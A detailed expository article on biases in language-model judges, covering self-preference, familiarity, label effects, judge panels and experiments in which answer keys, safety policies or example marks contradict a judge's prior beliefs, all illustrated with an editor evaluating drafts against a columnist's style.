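| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, following instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, maths | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 32.9% | −4.7 |
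| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| GPT-4, XSUM news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that, on average, 89.6% of measured self-preference comes from judges having trouble with hard questions. Individual results differ widely from that average. Cases with a negative surplus count as reductions of more than 100%, and they offset cases such as Gemma's, where about half the preference remained. The surplus was often largest for the bigger models, although the result for Qwen 2.5 72B on maths is based on only 20 questions.

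Having a judge reason before giving a verdict is a popular remedy for self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they did this. With the control, however, Roytburg and colleagues found the benefit inconsistent, and Qwen models often showed more self-preference when they reasoned first.

A judge with a small surplus can still be badly biased against the columnist. Suppose it prefers any chatbot's prose to a clipped human paragraph. It will choose its own draft over the human one about as often as it chooses another chatbot's draft over the human one, so its surplus will be near zero. The control detects only a preference for the judge's own text over similar text, but the editor also has to worry about a preference for chatbot prose in general.

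### Recognition and familiarity

Self-preference has two main explanations. The recognition explanation is that the judge detects that it wrote a text and rates it higher for that reason. The familiarity explanation is that the judge favours text it can easily predict, which usually includes its own.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B to compare summaries of news articles, sometimes choosing the better one and sometimes the one they had written. Without special training, GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. After training on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 identified theirs more than 90% of the time. Across the original and retrained models, those better at recognising their own summaries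 also preferred them more strongly.

This correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, and those models showed the same relationship between recognition and preference. The relationship may be general, but it could also be that many kinds of training affect both measures together. The researchers acknowledge that they had no human ratings of quality. As indirect evidence of bias, they found that the rates at which two judges preferred their own summaries to each other's added up to more than 100%. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, for example, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 55% of the time, at least one of those rates must be too high.

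Wataoka and colleagues proposed familiarity instead. They measured it by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the tokens (words or parts of words) in a text. Most of the judges tested favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. Later Llama models, including Llama 3.1, showed the same tendency. Perplexities were unavailable for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so low perplexity wasn't tested as an explanation for self-preference in the judge with the strongest bias.

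Newer studies give familiarity more support than recognition. Using the same two sets of news articles as Panickssery and colleagues, Roytburg and colleagues found that GPT-4 picked its own worse summaries less often than other models' worse summaries. If recognition raised a text's rating, GPT-4 should have picked its own more often. However, this result depends on GPT-5's judgments of which summaries were worse.

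Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from the judge's own family and −1.38 for text from other families, so a typical token was about twice as probable in text from the judge's own family. When they added predictability to their statistical model, the coefficient for family fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%. Predictability thus accounts statistically for much of the effect, but it may not be the cause, since text from the same family may have other features that the judge prefers. They also measured predictability only for the first 400 characters of each answer.

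In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in wording from the test. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story constraints from a list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. The same ten models then rated the selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because the constraints were ready-made sentences, no model's phrasing could be more familiar to a judge than another's. The models still chose differently enough that a simple classifier identified which one had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

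On a 7-point scale, GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points higher than the others, and Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 higher. But most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. After Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the selections and the harshness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06. This estimate excludes two judges that gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores. Including them raised it to 0.18 points, but the effect was not significant when the analysis allowed self-preference to vary between judges.

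This result suggests that distinctive choices aren't enough to produce self-preference. It is consistent with the bias depending on wording but doesn't establish this, because the same models didn't judge ordinary prose in this study. An editor who asks for a match in voice couldn't remove the wording to avoid such a bias.

### Telling the judge who wrote a text

Researchers can also test the effect of authorship by changing only the label on a text. Chae and colleagues chose pairs of selections that a judge had rated about equally, one made by the judge and one by another model. They then described each selection to the judge as "your own selection" in some runs and as the work of "another language model" in others.

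With the label "your own selection", the average ratings were 4.92 and 4.91 for the two kinds of selection. With the other label, they were 4.50 and 4.48. The label therefore changed the rating by about 0.4 points, while the real author made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher ratings with "your own selection". Compared with the ratings without labels, scores tended to be higher with that label and lower with the other.

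The effect may vary with the material. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on pairs of summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever XSUM summary was labelled as their own. Swapping the labels made no clear difference to their preferences on the CNN summaries, or to Llama 2's on either set.

When texts carry real model names, the models' reputations can also affect the ratings. Chae and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which judges rated blog posts higher under the name Claude and lower under the name Gemini, so the Gemini judge appeared biased against its own work. Chae and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Marioriyad and colleagues, which found that judges most favoured texts attributed to experts, followed by people in general, language models, and unknown authors.

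The editor can avoid this by removing names from the drafts, including file names and sign-offs such as "Here is the paragraph you asked for". To measure how much a label matters, she can show the judge the same pair twice, attributing draft A to the columnist the first time and draft B the second. If the judge only compares the drafts with the eight paragraphs, it should give the same verdict both times. A changed verdict doesn't prove favoritism, because a label is also evidence about who wrote a text. False labels test how much the judge relies on the label, and only labels that give no information about the target, such as the name of the model that produced each draft, come close to a pure test of bias.

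### Unusual exemplars

If familiarity drives self-preference, unusual exemplars make the problem worse. Draft B, with its clipped sentences and missing pronouns, is less predictable to most language models than draft A, so a bias toward predictable text favours A. The more distinctive the columnist's style is, the less a faithful imitation will resemble what the judge would write, and the judge may then prefer a weak imitation to a good one.

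Panickssery and colleagues' results are at least consistent with this. All three judges preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. One of the human summaries they print includes the line "Man says pickup truck was folded in half; he just has cut on face", which is about as clipped as draft B. Without human ratings, though, we can't tell how often the machine summaries were better.

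Exemplars can also change what the judge finds predictable. After eight clipped paragraphs, a ninth is less surprising. The editor could measure this with an open model that reports the probability of each token:

gain = average log-probability of a draft with the exemplars in the prompt − average log-probability without them

| | Without exemplars | With exemplars | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | −1.0 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
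| Draft B | −2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 |

In this invented example, the exemplars make B much more predictable and hardly affect A, which suggests that B matches them. But A was so much more predictable before the exemplars were added that it still is, so a judge that relies on predictability will choose A.

A researcher testing steered outputs has a related problem if the judge is the same model she steered. The unsteered output is what that model would normally write, so it should be more familiar to the judge than the steered output. Strong steering towards melancholy, for example, may make the text both more melancholy and less familiar. If the judge's preference falls as she increases the steering, she can't tell whether the text has lost the target quality or just moved away from the judge's usual prose. A judge from another model family would reduce this problem, but wouldn't remove it if both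 families write similarly.

### References written by a related model

A model often writes the reference, as GPT-4o did in Shi and colleagues' study. If the judge comes from the same family as that model, a candidate answer from that family will probably resemble the reference, and the judge may also favour it regardless of that resemblance, so a high score could come from either.

A researcher can separate them by independently varying which model writes the reference and which model judges. Suppose models F and G each write a candidate and a reference for the same 100 requests, and each judges all the pairs of candidates. The table uses invented figures to show the share of verdicts that favour F's candidate.

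| | Reference by F | Reference by G |
|---|---|---|
| Judge F | 72% | 48% |
| Judge G | 64% | 40% |

Changing the reference from G's to F's adds 24 points with either judge, so both judges are following the reference. Changing the judge from G to F adds eight points with either reference, so judge F favours F's text by eight points more than judge G does. A researcher who had only the 72% from judge F with F's references couldn't tell how much of it came from the reference and how much from the judge. Even with all four results, she couldn't tell whether one judge favours its own text by eight points or each does by four.

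She should also make sure the references for each request are equally good, because judges may rightly give more weight to a better one. A human-written reference would add a useful third column, since it is related to neither candidate.

A judge and a candidate model can also be related through training data. Awuni and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues on "preference leakage", which occurs when the judge overlaps with the source of the synthetic data that a candidate model learned from. A candidate model from another company may therefore still write like the judge. The models' names won't reveal this, but the judge's own writing might. The editor can ask the judge to write a boiler paragraph, then use a style embedding to see which draft is closer to it. If the judge keeps choosing drafts that resemble its own paragraph, even when the editor swaps in another writer's exemplars,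 it is probably favouring its own style.

### Judges from other families, and panels

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a model family that wrote neither the candidates nor the reference. This removes a bias that averaged 6.7 points in Awuni and colleagues' experiment, but the judge may still favour one family's style. In Soumik's *Judging the Judges*, judges compared 50 pairs of answers by Gemini and Claude, and their preferences didn't consistently follow their own families.

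A panel of judges from several families can balance these preferences. If one draft is by Claude and the other by GPT, a panel with one Claude judge, one GPT judge and one judge from another family gives each draft one related judge. Replacing the GPT judge with a second Claude judge would make the panel worse, because only the Claude draft would have related judges. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel from equal numbers of each family to a different mix altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes.

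Panels also reduce random errors, provided that the judges make different ones. Three judges that are each right 75% of the time, with independent errors, will produce the right majority verdict 84% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority will still be right only 75% of the time. For judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging *m* sets of ratings reduces random error as much as averaging

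*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

independent sets. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent judges, and adding more can never bring the total above 2.

A majority vote can even strengthen a bias that the judges share, such as the preference for markdown that Soumik measured. Without ties, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B would choose the markdown version 88%, 84% and 70% of the time. If their verdicts were otherwise independent, a majority vote of the three would choose markdown 91% of the time, more often than any of them alone. For a columnist who writes in plain paragraphs, this panel would be a worse judge than Llama alone, even though its models come from three companies.

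In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a panel's judgements by correcting each judge towards the group. Ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, answered 500 prompts and judged one another's answers. GLM-4 Flash gave itself a win rate of 34%, while the other judges gave it 18%. GPT-4o gave itself 26%, while the others gave it 42%. Both differed from the group by 16 percentage points, although GLM-4 Flash's bias looks larger in relative terms, since it rated itself 90% higher than the others did and GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower.

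Zhang and colleagues rank the models with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which each win raises a player's score and each loss lowers it. A small neural network adjusts how much each verdict counts, using several measures of how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer. Its training uses no human labels and rewards it for bringing the judges' ratings closer to the group average.

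If the training works, the method will reduce disagreement, so less disagreement isn't evidence of greater accuracy. A more useful test compared the judges' rankings with human rankings on 100 new prompts, and the average correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Some judges that were already accurate may have become slightly worse.

A consensus helps when the judges err in different directions. Suppose one judge overrates a model by 60 points, another overrates it by 20 and a third underrates it by 50. Their average rating is only 10 points too high, so moving all three to the average makes each more accurate. If they instead overrate it by 60, 50 and 40 points, the average is still 50 points too high. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method may reinforce a bias that most of the judges share.

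In the columnist's case, the bias the judges are most likely to share is a preference for smooth, complete prose, so adding more language models to the panel may only make the wrong verdict more consistent. Giving the whole panel examples from a different writer, whose style is closer to draft A (an exemplar swap), would reveal this.

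## Experiments in which the instructions or examples contradict the judge

When the columnist's style matches the judge's own preferences, a correct verdict doesn't show which of the two the judge followed. Answer keys have the same problem. A judge that accepts "Shere Khan" as the name of Mowgli's enemy may have relied on the key or on what it learned about *The Jungle Book* in training. To find out which, an experimenter has to make the two conflict, for example by giving the judge a key that contradicts what it learned.

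### Swapping the answer key

Lee and colleagues did this with questions from four datasets, including SciQ, which covers science, and PopQA, whose questions are mostly about people. In their random swaps, they replaced each reference answer with an answer of the same type from another question, such as a person for a person. In the Mowgli question, the actor Bing Russell replaced Shere Khan. They kept only swapped references that all thirteen of their judges marked as wrong. GPT-4o then wrote two candidates for each question, one giving the original answer and one the swapped answer.

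This produces four pairings of reference and candidate. The judge should accept a candidate that matches the reference, however absurd the reference is. The table shows how a judge would act under each of four possible rules.

| Reference | Candidate | Follow the reference | Follow own knowledge | Require both | Accept either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
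| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Accept | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Reject | Accept | Reject | Accept |

Every rule gives the right verdicts with the original reference, so ordinary accuracy figures can't show which rule a judge uses. With the swapped reference, a judge that follows the reference still scores 100%, and a judge that uses only its own knowledge scores 0%. A judge that accepts only candidates that are true and match the reference scores 50%, as does a judge that accepts candidates meeting either condition.

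Lee and colleagues measure the effect of the swap with an accuracy gap:

gap = accuracy with the original references − accuracy with the swapped references

These are the results for random swaps on SciQ, in percentages. The thinking models are versions of Qwen3 trained to write out their reasoning before they answer.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Matching candidates accepted after the swap | Non-matching candidates accepted after the swap |
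|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 97.8 | 56.7 | 32.1 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3 4B (2025) | 99.1 | 54.7 | 18.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking (2025) | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3 30B (2025) | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking (2025) | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 8.2 |

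Lee and colleagues conclude that judges ignore the reference and rely on knowledge from training, which describes Llama 3.3 70B fairly well but not GPT-4o. Llama accepted the true answer almost twice as often as the answer that matched the reference. If GPT-4o had ignored the reference, it would have accepted nearly all the true answers, but it accepted only 14.5% of them. It behaved more like a judge that requires an answer both to be true and to match the reference, which is impossible when the reference is false. The small thinking model made the opposite mistake and accepted most answers of both kinds.

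The type of error matters to anyone who uses a judge to compare two systems. Suppose one chatbot always gives the answer in the key and another always gives the answer the judge believes. GPT-4o would pass them at about the same rate, making its verdicts useless for choosing between them, and Llama would rank them in the wrong order.

SciQ is also an extreme case. Random swaps lowered Llama's accuracy by 59.8 points on SciQ and 13.5 on PopQA, and GPT-4o's by 48.7 points on SciQ and 27.1 on PopQA. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' firm knowledge of science. Another possible reason is that many of SciQ's answers are ordinary words such as "volcanoes", which have no obvious type to match, so random swaps may have produced more nonsense there. A judge might reasonably treat a nonsensical key as a mistake.

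Results with more believable references support this. Lee and colleagues also had GPT-5 write plausible wrong answers, such as "glaciers" for a question about what Iceland is made of. With these as references, Llama accepted 94.1% of the matching candidates on SciQ, up from 30.3% with random swaps, and GPT-4o accepted 60.5%, up from 14.0%. Llama still accepted the true answer in 36.5% of cases, so it hadn't fully switched to the reference.

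### Swaps the judge agrees with

A judge's low accuracy after a swap could mean that it handles altered references poorly in general. To check, Lee and colleagues took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the dataset's, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The accuracy gap almost disappeared, so the judges could follow an altered reference when it matched their own answers.

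In this control, it is the original reference that contradicts the judge, so if every contradiction caused errors, the judge should have done worse with the original reference than with the swapped one. Its accuracy was about the same with both, probably because a judge isn't very sure of its answer to a question it gets wrong. Some of the disagreements were also slight. In one, the dataset's answer was "separationism" and GPT-4o's was "secularism".

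Other results suggest that a judge resists a reference more when the belief it contradicts is strong. The gap was larger when Lee and colleagues swapped in a famous person than when they swapped in an obscure one. A judge can confidently reject the claim that Dwayne Johnson played the Elephant Man, but it may have no information that would rule out an obscure actor. The gap was also smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model has reason to be less confident about.

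### Larger judges and newer judges

Lee and colleagues say that greater capacity doesn't remove the problem, based mostly on comparisons of model size. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, random swaps produced a gap of 23.7 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and 30.4 for the 32B version. The gap for Qwen3 was 23.7 points at 4B and 28.9 at 30B. A larger model may have learned more facts, so more of the references contradict what it learned.

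The results for OpenAI's models are very different. On the same questions, the gap was 37.3 points for GPT-4o, 27.2 for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for GPT-5. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, with either random or plausible swaps. GPT-5 wrote the plausible swaps, but its losses were nearly as small on the random ones, which it didn't write.

So the claim holds for size among the models without trained reasoning, but not for the strongest judge in the study. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, and GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in too many ways to identify what improved. GPT-5's result does show that the failure isn't an unavoidable limitation of LLM judges, as Lee and colleagues suggest. They didn't test any models from 2026.

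### Does reasoning help a judge follow the reference?

The Qwen3 results suggest that training a model to reason can help a lot. At 30B, the thinking version had a gap of 13.8 points on SciQ, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. At 4B, the gap fell only from 44.3 points to 40.0, though the model went from rejecting almost everything to accepting almost everything. The two versions of each model had different training, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

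Asking an ordinary model to reason had mixed effects. Lee and colleagues tried several prompts with GPT-4o, with these accuracy gaps:

| Prompt | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap | PopQA, random swap | PopQA, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Told to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
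| Reasons before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasons first, majority of several attempts | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

Reasoning reduced the gap for plausible swaps but raised it from 48.7 to 66.2 points for random swaps on SciQ. On PopQA, it reduced the gap for random swaps too. In the Mowgli case, GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that the reference was wrong and that the candidate repeated it, then marked the candidate incorrect. Lee and colleagues read the reasoning in 50 cases, all chosen because reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and GPT-4o had rejected the reference in every case. These cases show how the failure happens but not how often.

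The prompt that told GPT-4o to ignore outside knowledge narrowed the gap in every column, but most of it remained. The worked examples had little or no effect, even though they showed candidates correctly graded against false references. Other wording could widen the gap. With a grading prompt from earlier research, GPT-4o's gap for random swaps on SciQ was 74.3 points. An editor who rewords her prompt therefore has reason to test the judge again.

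### Safety judges with a different policy

Applying a written policy takes more interpretation than applying an answer key, so it is a little closer to judging by example. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether 13 judges would follow a safety policy that differed from their usual standards. Ten were general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three were trained specifically to judge safety. The models were released between 2024 and March 2026.

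The judges had to decide whether requests to a chatbot were safe. The basic policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. Under it, neutral information about most of these subjects was safe, and requests that promoted harm were unsafe. When Alloula and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt, the judges' accuracy changed by at most about two points.

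This could mean that the judges ignored the policy, or that they would have applied much the same policy anyway. Alloula and colleagues therefore wrote two policies that the judges would be less likely to apply unprompted. Policy A classed all content about self-harm as safe and all content about sex as unsafe. Policy B classed any text that mentioned one of the five subjects as unsafe, including requests such as "Where can I find resources on self-harm?"

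They measured steerability by how often the verdict changed with the policy:

steerability = verdicts that differ between the two policies / all verdicts

On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts. The judges changed about 5% on average. That figure includes any changes in the wrong direction, so the judges may have followed the new policies even less often.

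GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Steerability was not reliably related to accuracy under the basic policy, so someone who chooses a judge for its agreement with people may get one that won't follow an unusual policy. Steerable judges were also not necessarily good at using new facts about the material they were judging.

Alloula and colleagues tested that ability separately with 194 requests that used slang or referred to events after July 2024. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the judges' average F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06. Explanations taken from other requests had little effect. The judges also changed their verdicts more often on requests with rare words. They apparently used extra information mainly when they had little knowledge of their own.

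### What neutral labels change

Alloula and colleagues tested whether the judges failed to follow the policies because the task was framed as safety or because they misinterpreted the policies. They rewrote the task as ordinary sorting. The prompt described the same five subjects without mentioning safety, and the judges had to answer "1" or "2" instead of "unsafe" or "safe". Steerability more than doubled but still fell short of what the policies required.

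This suggests that much of the resistance comes from what the judges have learnt to call safe or unsafe. If they had simply failed to understand the requests or the new policies, changing the labels should not have helped. But the sorting prompt also listed, subject by subject, what belonged in each category, which may have made an unusual policy easier to apply. This layout had no general advantage, since accuracy under the basic policy was similar with both prompts, but it could have helped more with policies A and B.

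More changes didn't always mean more accurate verdicts. The table shows balanced accuracy under the new policies, averaged over the judges. Guessing would score 50%.

| Material | Policy A, safe/unsafe | Policy A, 1/2 | Policy B, safe/unsafe | Policy B, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in four languages | 57.5 | 68.1 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| The same requests with responses | 68.9 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 49.4 |
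| Requests with new slang or events | 62.5 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| The same requests with responses | 66.8 | 69.0 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Sorry-Bench requests with responses | 80.2 | 82.7 | 73.2 | 76.9 |

Sorry-Bench is a public set of harmful requests and chatbot responses, with its own versions of policies A and B. Neutral labels helped in eight of the ten comparisons, but in one they reduced accuracy from 68.4% to about chance. The judges scored only 67.2% on the multilingual requests even under the basic policy, so some of their errors under A and B were probably just misunderstandings of the requests.

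Another experiment gives some evidence against the idea that the word "unsafe" causes the resistance. Alloula and colleagues gave the judges an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. Most judges sorted texts about sport with more than 95% accuracy, using the usual safe and unsafe labels. Most also followed the policy on the multilingual requests, even though this meant labeling harmful requests safe. The exceptions included the Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya model, which got between 15% and 45% of those requests wrong.

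Most of these judges could ignore what they had learnt about safety when the policy was completely unfamiliar, but changed too few verdicts when it was a modified version of a familiar policy. Perhaps they mistook the modified policy for the usual one, though nobody has tested this. If this is right, an editor may have more trouble with a columnist who writes almost like a chatbot than with one who writes nothing like it.

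### Policies that changed more verdicts

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reports much larger changes from switching between a strict policy and a lenient one. The judges read records of AI agents' actions and decided whether the behaviour was safe. Both policies covered the same risks, but the strict one used phrases such as "any violation" and the lenient one asked for "clear and significant violations".

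| Judge | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% |

All but one of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe, the expected direction. GPT-5.6 Sol is a leading model from 2026, so at least one current judge clearly responds to the wording of a policy.

The choice of cases explains part of the difference from the 5% that Alloula and colleagues found. Weng and colleagues drew their cases from a benchmark where people had labelled each case under a strict standard and a lenient one. The two labels differ for only about 10% of the benchmark, but Weng and colleagues took half of their main sample from that 10%. If the 200 cases in this experiment had the same split, about half the verdicts should have changed. Three judges changed more than half, and two changed fewer. These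 counts don't show whether the judges changed the right verdicts.

The direction of the change may matter too. Policy B also changed how strict the judges had to be, and the judges tested by Alloula and colleagues barely followed it. But it required them to call plainly harmless requests unsafe, while a lenient policy on agents only requires a judge to overlook minor faults.

Weng and colleagues also reran identical prompts and found that the judges' verdicts changed in 0.7% to 6.8% of comparisons. If the judges used by Alloula and colleagues were equally variable, part of that study's 5% would be noise.

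In one test, Weng and colleagues moved a policy's exceptions to a separate section at the front without changing their meaning. This changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than a rerun did. The effect was largest for DeepSeek-V3.2, while GPT-5.6 Sol changed no more verdicts than it did on a rerun. A judge can therefore respond to a real difference between policies and still be influenced by irrelevant differences in how they are written.

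A weak judge may also fail to respond to a changed criterion or answer when its own beliefs aren't involved. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, criteria for answers to health questions. When they reversed a criterion and kept the answer, the verdict reversed, as it should have, in 16.8% of pairs with answers from Gemma and 32.2% with answers from Llama. When they kept the criterion and replaced an answer that met it with one that violated it, the verdict reversed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

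That last test doesn't ask the judge to accept an unusual standard, so strong beliefs probably don't explain most of the failures. The judge may have read carelessly, or the pairs may have been faulty, since another small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed criteria and both sets of answers. A low rate of changed verdicts is evidence of a rigid prior only if the same judge changes its verdicts properly when nothing contradicts that prior. Lee and colleagues made this comparison using references that the judge believed, and Alloula and colleagues made it using the policy on ball sports.

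### Reversing the marks on examples

The closest published test that uses examples is of personalised reward models. A reward model is trained to give higher scores to responses that people prefer. A personalised one is also given pairs of responses from a particular user's history, with one response in each pair marked as chosen and the other as rejected. These pairs are scored examples, although the model learns to use them through training and not from a prompt alone.

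Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" marks in such pairs without changing the responses. A user who had chosen short answers and rejected long ones would then appear to want long answers. The models, built on Qwen and Llama, changed only 14.05% of the predictions that had been right before the swap.

The models did use the examples. On one dataset, adding them raised accuracy on the training data from 48.4% to 97.1% for the Qwen model and from 49.6% to 99.8% for the Llama model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on clues in the history other than which responses the user had chosen, such as the questions the user had asked. A model could learn to recognise the kind of user from those questions and recall what such users prefer. The accuracy figures come from training data, so they may also include memorised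 answers.

For an editor, then, removing the examples isn't a sufficient test. Suppose she gives the judge four pairs, each with one paragraph marked "like him" and one marked "not like him". Accuracy might rise because the paragraphs show that the column is about local life, even if the judge ignores the marks. Reversing the marks would show whether the judge uses them. Wang and colleagues tried simple changes to the prompt and saw no improvement, so they developed a method that uses the marked pairs to adjust some of the model's weights.

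### What carries over to style and quality

Apparently nobody has published a direct test of whether a judge can follow examples that go against its preferences. In such a test, the examples might be deliberately clumsy prose, and the judge would have to choose the clumsier of two drafts because it matches them better. The experiments with facts and policies suggest that judges would have trouble doing this, but they don't show how much.

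GPT-5's small losses on facts are encouraging, but it only had to match each candidate to a key. With the eight paragraphs, a judge must first work out the voice, and its tastes could influence that step as well as its final choice. For example, it might treat the missing pronouns as mistakes instead of as part of the style.

A judge may follow examples of an editor's style more readily than a false reference answer or a new definition of harm. It can be certain that a reference answer naming Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy is wrong, but no fact rules out a clipped paragraph. Eight consistent paragraphs are also stronger evidence of what the editor wants than a single strange answer, which could be a typing error. Developers train models to recognise harmful requests and may want them to resist a prompt that redefines harm. They have no similar reason to make a judge resist examples of a columnist's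 punctuation, although training on people's preferences could still make it strongly favour polished prose.

The results with neutral labels suggest that the editor could ask "Which draft is more likely to come from the same set as these paragraphs?" instead of "Which draft is better, given these examples?", because the judge already associates the word "better" with certain kinds of writing. This might reduce the influence of the judge's taste, as the labels 1 and 2 did for safety, but the effect on style is untested, and the accuracy results show that such a change can also do harm.

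A direct test could follow the design of Lee and colleagues. Researchers would write a polished draft and a clumsy draft on the same subject, then have the judge choose between them after seeing polished exemplars, clumsy exemplars, or none. The condition without exemplars would measure the judge's existing preference between the drafts. If the judge chose the draft that matched the exemplars 95% of the time with polished exemplars and 60% with clumsy ones, the accuracy gap would be 35 percentage points.

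Such experiments would also need separate ratings of each draft. When the exemplars are clumsy, a judge that requires a draft both to be well written and to match the exemplars would reject both drafts, and a forced choice would hide this. The experiments should also include exemplars with an odd feature that has little to do with quality, such as a place name in every opening sentence. If the judge favored drafts that shared this feature but not drafts that shared the clumsiness, its own preferences about writing quality would be the likely cause. If it favored neither, it probably couldn't use the exemplars well.

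## Evidence on the criteria a judge forms from examples

To follow the eight paragraphs, a judge has to find what they have in common. It may do this by describing the voice in words, such as "wry, short sentences", and then comparing each draft with that description instead of with the paragraphs. If judges work this way, an editor who left out the rubric because she couldn't write a good one is still using a rubric, which the judge wrote and she may never see.

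The hypothesis has two steps. The judge turns the exemplars *E* into a description *T*, then reaches its verdict from *T* and the candidates:

*T* = *D*(*E*)

*R* = *J*(*x*, *T*, *C*₁, *C*₂)

Once the description *T* is fixed, the exemplars no longer affect the verdicts. Two sets of exemplars that lead to the same description must therefore lead to the same verdicts, however different the sets are. A draft is also not penalized for getting a feature wrong if the description omits it.

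### How a caricature can win

Suppose each of the eight paragraphs has mostly clipped sentences, one long sentence and a single joke. One model writes a faithful imitation:

> The boiler broke on Tuesday. A man came, looked at it and left. He rang on Thursday to say the part was in Leeds and would come down as soon as somebody found the van. We wore coats indoors.

Another writes a caricature:

> Boiler died. Typical. Man came. Man left. Man charged. Lovely. Cold now. Very cold. Splendid.

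| | Typical exemplar | Faithful imitation | Caricature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence | 10 words | 9.5 words | 1.7 words |
| Longest sentence | 27 words | 26 words | 2 words |
| Ironic remarks | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The imitation is closer to the exemplars on every row, but a judge that applies the criterion "wry, short sentences" will pick the caricature because it has shorter sentences and more irony.

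The description omits the long sentence. It also records the direction in which the columnist departs from ordinary prose, but not how far. Let *x* be a list of measurements of a draft, *μ* the same measurements for a typical exemplar, and *u* a unit vector pointing toward wrier, more clipped text.

score from the description = *u* · *x*

score from matching = −‖*x* − *μ*‖

When a draft overshoots the columnist by *k*, so that *x* = *μ* + *ku*, its score from the description rises by *k* and its score from matching falls by *k*. More exaggeration therefore always raises the description score. This matters for steered outputs because a researcher who steers too hard may produce exaggerated text.

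A judge using a better description, such as "sentences average ten words, with one of about 27", would reject the caricature. So a judge that works from a verbal description can still give good verdicts, but they can't be better than the description.

### Three ways to use the exemplars

A judge might write down a description before giving its verdict, form one without writing it down, or match the drafts to the examples without any description.

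| Test | Written description | Unwritten description | Matching without a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a description before the verdict | The judge already gives one | Few verdicts change | Many verdicts may change |
| Replace the exemplars with the judge's description | Few verdicts change | Few verdicts change | Many verdicts may change |
| Change a feature of the exemplars that the description omits | No effect | No effect | Verdicts can change |

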